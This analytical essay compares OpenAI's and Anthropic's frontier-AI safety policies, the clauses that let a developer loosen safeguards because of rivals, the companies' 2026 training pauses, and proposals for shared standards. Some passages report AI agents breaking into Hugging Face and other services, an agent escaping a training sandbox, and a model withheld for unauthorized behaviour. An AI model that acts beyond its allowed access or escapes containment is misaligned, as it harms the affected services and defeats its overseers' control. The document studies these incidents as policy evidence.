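The timing of approval is less clear. The board and the trust approve a report, but Anthropic may publish these reports up to six months apart, and the policy does not expressly require the board and the trust to give approval before each new model goes on sale. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but that analysis is separate from the report.

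Under the policy, the trust can also request an external review of a report, and Anthropic must arrange one if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. The reviewers can criticize Anthropic's reasoning but cannot stop a release.

Anthropic also sets a lower limit, which, unlike OpenAI's, does not depend on what rivals do. The company plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which include automatic filters, controls on who may bypass them, and security measures. If a rival released a similar model with no filters, OpenAI's lower limit would fall almost to nothing, but Anthropic's would stay the same unless the company amended its policy.

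### Changing the policies themselves

Neither company has to wait before it changes its policy. Anthropic promised in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy to publish changes before they took effect. In the July 2026 version, it promises to publish them on or before the effective date, so the public may get no advance notice. The practical difference is small, because the earlier versions set no minimum notice period.

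The board still has to approve every change in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic records the changes in its changelog. Even with these requirements, Anthropic revised its policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about once every five weeks.

Many revisions do not weaken anything. One of the four, in April, gave the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But in May 2025, Anthropic used a revision to narrow one of its security standards, and it did not need the footnote about rivals to do so. The standard no longer had to cover threats from sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that handle its models' weights. Anthropic argued that the dangers behind the standard did not depend much on the few employees who might be capable of stealing a model.

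OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The board does not have to approve a change, though it may reverse one. The framework sets no notice period and no deadline for publishing a new version.

The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to present important changes to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary for oversight. OpenAI must also publish the changes and its reasons no later than 30 days after the update. A US agency, by contrast, normally has to publish a regulation at least 30 days before it takes effect.

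### The clauses compared

The table lists the exceptions and promises that depend on rivals. None of the companies' clauses requires a separate review after a company uses it, so the last row lists reviews that apply to each policy in general.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | May lower safeguards in one capability area | May loosen restrictions in an emergency | May lower required safeguards | Promises to delay in two situations |
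| Trigger | Rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Reckless actor likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, and AI can help stop it | Rival passes, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Anthropic has a significant lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
| Evidence | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk does not meaningfully rise | A compelling case | Not specified | Clear or strong evidence about rivals |
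| Decision-maker | Company leadership, which the board may reverse | Board, after consulting the trust and governments | Board, in consultation with the trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust if the argument about rivals plays a major role |
| Lower limit | More protective than the rival | None | None | Safeguards planned regardless of rivals |
| Publicity | Acknowledge the change and show that safeguards remain stronger than the rival's | Present the case publicly as far as possible | Publish the change first and acknowledge the overall risk | Risk Report every three to six months |
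| Expiry | None | None | None | No date, but the promise about a lead ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has one |
| Later review | Framework review at least once a year | Quarterly internal report to the board and trust | Outside check of procedures about once a year | Outside check of procedures about once a year, and external review of some Risk Reports |

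## Has any developer used such a clause?

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced lowering its safeguards because of a rival. Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back insufficiently protected models regardless of what its rivals did, but it did so by rewriting its policy, so it needed no exception. Both companies also delayed models or training in the second half of the year, and both said the delays hurt them competitively.

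### How much the silence proves

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its competitor clause. It has not acknowledged any, which is some evidence that it has made none. Journalists would probably have noticed an acknowledgement, since they covered the clause when it appeared in April 2025. One press report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked the clause to growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly.

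The strength of this evidence depends on how far one trusts OpenAI to keep its promise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent chance that OpenAI has used the clause, and expects the company to acknowledge any use 80 percent of the time. Of 100 companies in OpenAI's position, 80 would never use the clause, 16 would use it and acknowledge it, and 4 would use it and keep quiet. If OpenAI is silent, the chance that it has used the clause is therefore 4 in 84, or about 5 percent. If the observer expects an acknowledgement only 30 percent of the time, silence lowers the chance only from 20 percent to about 15 percent (14 in 94).

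Outsiders cannot easily check, because they cannot see OpenAI's internal security and monitoring.

A statement by OpenAI's leaders also makes it less likely that the company used the clause. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared safety standards. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they said it is difficult to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, which is hard without knowing what safeguards the rival has. The remark was general, though, and OpenAI might know enough about one particular rival, such as a company that lets anyone download its model.

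Anthropic's record is easier to check because any use of its footnote about rivals would have required a published change to the policy. The footnote was in force from October 2024 until February 2026. In its changelog, Anthropic lists two revisions in that period, in March and May 2025, and gives no reason involving rivals for either.

The May revision narrowed a security standard in the same month that Anthropic first put that standard into effect. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic would otherwise have missed its own requirement. Even if that is true, Anthropic would have been adjusting a rule it found hard to meet, without using a competitor exception.

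### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic announced its new policy on February 24, 2026, and gave several reasons for dropping the unconditional promise. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act by showing them clear test results, but the unclear results were weak evidence for acting.

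The company also blamed politics, writing that government action had been slow and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, it doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

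These reasons do not include a rival's release of a dangerous system. Anthropic had met its existing standard alone, at what it called a reasonable cost, but it was worried about safeguards for more capable models that it had not yet built. It could have technically kept the old promise by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

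Anthropic's argument about the danger of pausing alone was a forecast. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic still wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The old footnote required evidence about a particular rival, so it would have been hard to invoke based on such a general forecast. The rewrite required no finding about any rival and no more approval than the footnote did.

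A company that can rewrite its requirements this easily has little reason to use an exception. Suppose its policy requires a security measure that takes six months to build, and a rival releases a similar model in the second month. To use an exception, the company would have to gather evidence about the rival and explain why the conditions apply. It could instead delete the requirement from its policy and release its model the next day. An outside reviewer checking whether the company had complied with its policy would then find no violation.

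OpenAI is in much the same position. A US agency is not, because Congress wrote the comment requirement and the agency cannot amend it.

Rewriting a policy does have drawbacks. Anthropic had to explain publicly why it was giving up a promise it had made for more than two years, and if a company does this often, nobody will rely on its promises. An open rewrite is also easier to criticize than a quiet decision that existing safeguards are good enough. But Anthropic did not restore the old commitment in response to criticism, and no outside body had the power to restore it.

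### Release decisions that compare a model with its rivals

A developer can also let rivals' models influence a release without changing its policy or invoking a clause. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so its developer cannot take it back or reliably add safeguards later.

Altman gave this as a reason for caution when he postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. He did so despite direct competition from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which that same day released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests.

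Before the August release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They reported in a published risk assessment that even this version performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the High level in both areas. After comparing it with other developers' open-weight models, they concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in such models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI said that these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

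The framework did not require the safeguards for High models in this case, so OpenAI did not need its competitor clause. OpenAI's comparison with rivals was an additional argument for a release the framework already allowed.

The same comparison would matter more for a model at the High level, where OpenAI could use it in an ordinary review to justify lighter safeguards. So the lack of announcements under the competitor clause is almost no evidence of how often rivals' models affect OpenAI's decisions.

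Anthropic's current policy makes this kind of reasoning easier to spot. Anthropic must explain such comparisons in its Risk Reports, and it promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' systems.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The best evidence that developers can resist competitive pressure is the delays they imposed on themselves in 2026. OpenAI's delay began after its models broke into Hugging Face and, Fortune (2026) reports, four other services that the company did not name.

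OpenAI immediately stopped some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced further measures. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on August 28. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

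Altman's explanation was nearly the opposite of the reasoning behind a competitor clause. A forum post, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, quotes him as writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI kept its largest run on hold even though its closest rival was not doing the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

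OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing both training and testing of its most capable models, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment used for training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's later statement that it did so "at a real competitive cost". That statement comes from the November essay, in which OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, so the company had a reason to stress its competitive disadvantage. The length of the pause is unclear. Infocom reports that the news site TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether it was still going on.

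On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's Saachi Jain, quoted in Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026), said a model has to stay within the scope of its task without becoming negligent when it meets obstacles.

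This decision is weaker evidence of restraint than the training pauses. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a new product to sell. Customers also dislike software that exceeds its instructions, so a company might delay such a model for commercial reasons.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's postponement of its next model's training from November to January is more informative, because the company says no incident caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage of Dario Amodei's November 30 essay. Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it then had, and it delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, until it could meet the higher standard.

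Amodei compared the delay of at least six weeks with companies' leads over their competitors. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another US company. He wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of such a lead.

The loss could be larger if progress is speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. He also said that Anthropic would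 extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. But it also reports that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a stock market filing on October 26. The filing listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, the blog's author believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

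Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI, so investors were apparently not alarmed. The rise does not show that they welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining major share indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it.

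Anthropic may have lost more through an earlier decision. Tech Trenches reports that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later said it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points.

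In November the company also adopted a short fixed wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides which research qualifies.

### What the delays reveal about competitive pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important work for weeks while competing closely, and neither made its decision conditional on rivals doing the same. These delays weaken the claim that a leading developer would lose too much by waiting alone.

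These cases are a mild test of that claim, though. The companies chose when to stop and when to resume. The training pauses of known length lasted weeks, although Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months. OpenAI was also under heavy public scrutiny after its agents had broken into other organizations' systems, so carrying on would have been damaging too. A competitor clause would be most tempting if a safeguard took a year to build while a careless rival took the company's customers. Neither company has publicly faced that choice.

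The pauses also bring the industry closer to part of the situation Anthropic feared. Anthropic wrote in July, before OpenAI announced its pauses, that no careful developer had yet paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Since then, both companies have held back while competitors continued. Neither has shown that those competitors lacked strong safeguards, or that its own pause made the world less safe.

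## Does a rival's weaker standard justify lowering one's own?

A rival's weaker standard justifies lowering one's own only if the safeguard no longer prevents much harm. That can happen when attackers would switch to the rival's model. It is unlikely for dangers that each system creates by itself, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A developer also usually knows too little about its rivals to be sure that its own safeguard now prevents little harm. Every developer can make the same argument, so small increases in risk from several companies can add up to a large one.

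### Why a careful developer might follow a careless one

When METR first proposed safety frameworks, it feared that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could. It suggested an exception, reproduced in Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), for a developer that believed the risks from other companies were unacceptably high. If the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including lobbying hard for regulation, it could in some cases keep building more powerful models, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

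OpenAI's clause requires nearly the opposite finding, that lower safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. That finding is easier for a company to publish than METR's admission, and it gives the public less reason for alarm.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Writing in a personal capacity, he says METR's wording was based on overestimates of how clearly tests would reveal danger and how willing governments would be to act. He also thinks it is a mistake to get responsible developers to slow down when others won't.

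Karnofsky's main example is security. Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would have to protect its most capable future models from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

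He considers two ways such a pause might still be worthwhile. Other developers might pause too, which he finds implausible, or the pause might alarm governments into acting. He thinks the second might not work in a "grey zone", when a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He expects this period to last a long time, and a company that paused during it might seem to be crying wolf. He does not rule out a pause to raise the alarm if the evidence and the politics were better.

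Karnofsky also wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". A burdensome safeguard with little benefit takes safety staff away from better work, tempts people to follow the letter of the policy instead of its purpose, and turns others against safety measures in general.

Anthropic adds an argument about influence. According to GovAI, the company believes that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research and let careless developers set the pace. Amodei describes how this influence works in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who turned down other companies to tell those companies which safety practices attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practices. A leading company can influence the others more strongly.

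The influence argument is the weaker of the two. Amodei himself notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. His recruits also spread a practice because Anthropic follows it, so if Anthropic dropped the practice to stay ahead, others would have nothing to copy. And almost any safeguard that slows a company down reduces its influence somewhat, so the argument sets no limit on how far the company may cut its safeguards.

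The argument about marginal risk is more serious, because sometimes it is simply true that a safeguard has become pointless.

### How small increases add up

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows where the argument goes wrong. Suppose a rival releases a dangerous model that creates a 1 percent chance of severe harm each year. Five other developers have similar models. Each adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk with its safeguards in place, and 0.2 points without them. (Simply adding the risks is accurate enough when they are this small.)

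If all five companies keep their safeguards, the total is 1 + 5 × 0.05, or 1.25 percent. If one removes them, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 4 × 0.05, or 1.40 percent. That company can fairly say that it added only 0.15 points, compared with the rival's full point. But the other four can say the same, and if all five remove their safeguards, the total is 1 + 5 × 0.2, or 2.0 percent, which is 60 percent higher than if all five had kept them.

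| Developers without safeguards (illustrative) | Yearly chance of severe harm | Added by the latest developer | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rival | 1.25% | – | – |
| The rival and one other | 1.40% | 0.15 points | 12% |
| The rival and two others | 1.55% | 0.15 points | 11% |
| The rival and three others | 1.70% | 0.15 points | 10% |
| The rival and four others | 1.85% | 0.15 points | 9% |
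| The rival and all five others | 2.00% | 0.15 points | 8% |

The last column shows that the argument becomes easier to make as the situation gets worse. Each developer adds the same danger, but the fifth adds a smaller share of the total than the first. A more dangerous rival has the same effect. If the rival's model created a 10 percent chance of severe harm, one company's loosening would still add 0.15 percentage points, but this would increase the total by only about 1.5 percent.

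OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully might not prevent this, because the company has not said how large a meaningful increase is. If all five developers had the same condition and treated 0.2 points as the smallest meaningful increase, each would pass the test separately, but the total would still rise by 0.75 points.

An extra 0.15 points is also not obviously negligible. If a severe event killed 5,000 people, it would mean 7.5 more deaths a year on average. A company might still decide that the safeguard costs too much, but it should then defend that decision directly instead of pointing to the rival's larger number.

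The damage from one company loosening its safeguards depends on whether others follow, and would be limited if the other four kept theirs. But GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, many of them modeled on it, and worries that some will treat the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI published its competitor clause about six months after Anthropic adopted its footnote, which gives some reason to expect imitation, though both companies faced the same pressures and may have acted independently.

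### Why "more protective" is a low bar

OpenAI promises that its safeguards will stay more protective than the rival's. In the example, a company that kept only enough safeguards to cut its added risk from 0.2 points to 0.19 would satisfy this promise if the rival had none. If all five companies did so, the total risk would be 1.95 percent. The promise would have prevented only 0.05 of the 0.75 points that the companies could have added by removing all their safeguards.

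The promise stops developers from undercutting one another without limit, because any developer that makes it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum. If four other companies strengthened their safeguards, OpenAI's minimum would not change, because the clause compares OpenAI only with the developer whose conduct triggered it. A new company with even weaker safeguards could trigger the clause again and lower the minimum further.

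### What the critics say

Critics attacked OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signaling that none of its safety promises were permanent, and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions.

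Neither addressed the clause's conditions in those comments, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 count against Marcus's claim that only competition matters. But a race to the bottom can happen without any company being reckless. In the example above, five developers together double the yearly risk from the rival's model, even though each accurately describes its own share.

GovAI objects that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause but used its footnote about rivals to go ahead, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't". GovAI concludes that openly dropping the promise was better than either doing this or pausing and falling behind.

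Strict rules can distort a company's judgment too. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky writes that the company's risk assessment was subject to "distortive pressures". Under a strict rule, a developer has a reason to understate what its model can do, and under a competitor exception, how much its model adds to the danger. In both cases, the developer has a large financial stake in its own assessment.

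Openness about a weaker commitment is better than a false calculation, as GovAI argues, but it does not replace the safeguards. GovAI thinks that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It also disagrees with Karnofsky about the value of a pause as a warning. A company that stopped selling its best model would give credible evidence that it took the danger seriously. People would react less to a report calling the risk unacceptable if the company then released the model anyway.

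Karnofsky's own account contains evidence for firm requirements. He believes Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons because of its policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and researchers put new filters first largely because the policy required results. This pressure would have been weaker if managers could have expected the requirement to be dropped after a rival's careless release. Karnofsky would answer that the pressure comes from the embarrassment of missing a public goal and does not need an unbreakable promise. That is probably right for a goal the company can reach in a year, but less so for one it already expects to miss.

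### Seeing a rival's safeguards

A competitor exception works as intended only if the developer knows how weak the rival's safeguards are, and even the rival's employees may disagree about that. Karnofsky reports that people at Anthropic had different understandings of the security standard it adopted in 2025. Some thought it required Anthropic to prevent theft by a sophisticated employee with authorized access to the model's weights, while others thought it did not. An outsider reading the published standard is unlikely to have understood it better.

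Published reports help only if they are honest and on time. Goldman and Kahn reported that in the week OpenAI announced its clause, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. They also quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said developers were launching models long before publishing the documentation they had promised, or without publishing it at all.

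Making such reports compulsory would not entirely solve this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one document for complying with California's law and another that it uses in practice.

Independent evaluators who work inside a company could see more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz reports that the access has so far fallen short, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. A careless rival is also the most likely to trigger a competitor clause and probably the least willing to let evaluators in.

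### Comparing two models

A developer must also know that the rival's model is about as dangerous as its own, but the industry has no agreed scale for this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text on average, and lower scores are better. On a logarithmic version of the scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

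A common score would make it much harder for a company to claim without evidence that a rival's model was equivalent. But Pachocki admits that developers test on different texts and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The score also misses the large gains that models make by reasoning in steps, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because OpenAI calculated them on its own internal code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems fair.

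Even an accurate measure of a model's capability would not show how much danger the model adds, as Anthropic found when its biology tests gave ambiguous results. A company that cannot tell whether its own model is dangerous has little basis for claiming that it adds little to the danger from a rival's model.

### When an extra source adds little

Suppose a developer does know enough about the rival. Whether its safeguards still matter then depends on the kind of harm.

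The competitor argument is strongest for misuse by people who can switch to a rival's model. In the example, suppose 90 percent of the harm from removing a company's safeguards would have happened anyway through the rival's model. One company removing its safeguards would then add 0.015 percentage points instead of 0.15, and all five doing so would raise the total from 1.25 to about 1.33 percent. If the safeguards were expensive or blocked many legitimate researchers, removing them could be reasonable.

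Some attackers will not switch, however. They may not know about the other model, or may lack the skill or equipment to run it. A popular chatbot could reach many people who would never download a model.

The argument also excuses too much. Once two models offer the same dangerous help, each developer can truthfully say that blocking it alone would achieve little, because attackers would use the other model. If both developers accept this reasoning, neither blocks it, even though blocking it on both models would remove most of the danger. Even the rival that caused the problem could use this defense once one other company followed it.

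When a company lowers its standard, it adds the same risk of losing control of a model whether or not a rival's standard is already weaker. Amodei writes that whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. A rival's conduct changes none of these. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, better monitoring at OpenAI could have helped stop them, however carelessly another company ran its own models.

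A competitor exception makes some sense for safeguards against misuse that a freely available model already allows, but very little for safeguards against a model's own behavior. OpenAI's clause covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on the same terms. OpenAI could distinguish misuse from model behavior by carefully applying the clause's condition about overall risk, but the clause doesn't require this.

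### Common standards

The best response to a careless rival is a rule that also covers the rival. If such a rule had applied before the release in the example and had cut the rival's risk to 0.05 percentage points, the same as each of the other developers', the six developers would together have created a yearly risk of 0.30 percent. The five careful companies could not have got the total below 1 percent by themselves, whatever safeguards they used.

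Karnofsky was pessimistic about coordination in February 2026. He wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that better coordination was not a main goal of safety frameworks. GovAI thinks the collective-action problem is real. It argues that if companies can't be careful unless their rivals are too, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push harder for regulation that binds all of them.

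By autumn both leading companies were asking for common rules. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and that developers had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that governments might have to give these companies limited exemptions from antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards for evaluating models and reporting incidents.

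More detailed proposals followed in November. Pachocki suggested that developers commit to a common limit, based partly on perplexity, and not cross it until they could better understand and monitor their models. One possible condition for crossing it was a successor to today's method of monitoring models, which is to read their written reasoning.

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. According to People Matters, the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

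People Matters also quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than build it in a way that gives up human control. This promise is hard to reconcile with a competitor clause. If OpenAI means it, no rival's carelessness could justify going ahead with a system that OpenAI could not control. The company could make the promise more credible by excluding such systems from the clause when it rewrites its framework.

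InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. A voluntary limit would not bind a developer that refused to join, so the others would still have the same reason to want an exception.

Amodei's own proposal, published a few hours earlier, gives governments a much larger role. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes five principles for a law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

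- Developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or an outside organization with government approval, would test and audit the models. Authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
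- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

For companies under such a law, the last principle would remove most of the argument for a competitor exception. A developer could report a rival to a regulator with the power to inspect and stop it, instead of judging the rival's safeguards itself and then lowering its own.

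Even this proposal has critics on several sides. Mowshowitz supports much of it but asks who would decide whether a risk report or test was good enough, and what would happen to a company that failed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

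Others distrust the call to slow down because of who made it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A leading company does gain if everyone has to slow down and stay in their current positions. This is a good reason not to let developers write the standard, but a weaker reason to oppose one written by a legislature. Amodei also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

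A common standard could also end up too low. If developers have to agree on it unanimously, the least careful one can hold out for weak terms and so set the minimum for the whole industry, much as it does under OpenAI's clause. Amodei's proposal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, partly guards against this by letting states exceed the federal minimum in most areas and by keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the law.

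A national law would still not bind foreign rivals. A wait of 60 to 90 days would equal between a sixth and a half of the 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models that Amodei estimates, although the loss would be smaller because other research could continue. Amodei thinks the United States can still take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as restricting chip exports. He also wants an agreement with China but warns, NDTV Profit reports, that it would have to address the risk of secret violations. A government that suspected cheating would want permission to stop complying, and would have the same difficulty as OpenAI in checking whether its suspicion was true.

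## How have other legal systems kept such exceptions narrow?

In Finland, a change to the constitution normally has to wait until after the next election. Parliament can skip the wait only if five-sixths of the votes cast support doing so, which means about a sixth of its members can block an exception. Finland also puts end dates on some of the laws it passes this way, and a committee of members of parliament reviews whether they are constitutional. However, the five-sixths requirement did not make exceptions rare for much of the twentieth century.

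### The five-sixths rule

Finland's constitution, in the official translation on the legal database Finlex, lets parliament pass an ordinary bill as early as the third day after its first reading ends. If a bill changes the constitution, parliament first votes by simple majority to postpone it until after the next election. The new parliament may then pass it by a two-thirds majority, but may not change its substance. Finland normally holds elections every four years, so the wait can range from a few months to almost four years, depending on the bill's timing.

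Anckar (1988) explains in *Evading Constitutional Inertia* that the drafters of the 1919 constitution wanted the wait to prevent sudden changes, leave time for careful thought, and let voters have their say. They also saw that some changes might be urgent, so they kept a faster route introduced by a 1906 reform. Parliament can declare a bill urgent by five-sixths of the votes cast and then pass it immediately by two-thirds.

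Holding two votes lets a member support a change and still vote against rushing it, so the second majority is not redundant even though five-sixths is more than two-thirds.

A five-sixths majority requires at least five votes in favor for every vote against. In a parliament of 200 members, 34 can block urgency if everyone votes. Abstaining or staying away is much weaker opposition, because only votes cast count. If 30 members vote against, urgency needs 150 votes in favor, whether the other 20 members abstain or are absent.

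A large majority is a reasonable substitute for careful thought, because a government rarely controls five-sixths of the seats, so it usually has to persuade some of its opponents. It does not replace the voters' say, because even a unanimous parliament might pass something the public would have rejected at an election.

The rule also has an exception for treaties. A bill that brings a treaty into force needs only a two-thirds majority, with no waiting period, even if it concerns the constitution. But the constitution forbids treaty obligations that endanger its democratic foundations.

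### Laws that break the constitution without changing it

Parliament can use the fast route either to change the constitution's wording permanently or to pass an exceptive act, a law that conflicts with the constitution but leaves its wording unchanged.

Finland's exceptive acts date from Russian rule. In 1809 the Emperor promised to honor Finland's fundamental laws, which dated from its time as part of Sweden. By the 1860s the laws were out of date, but Finnish politicians were reluctant to involve Russian officials in rewriting them. They left the text as it was and made exceptions to it, using the procedure for constitutional changes. Finland kept the method after independence, partly because it had proved useful in the unrest around the civil war of 1918.

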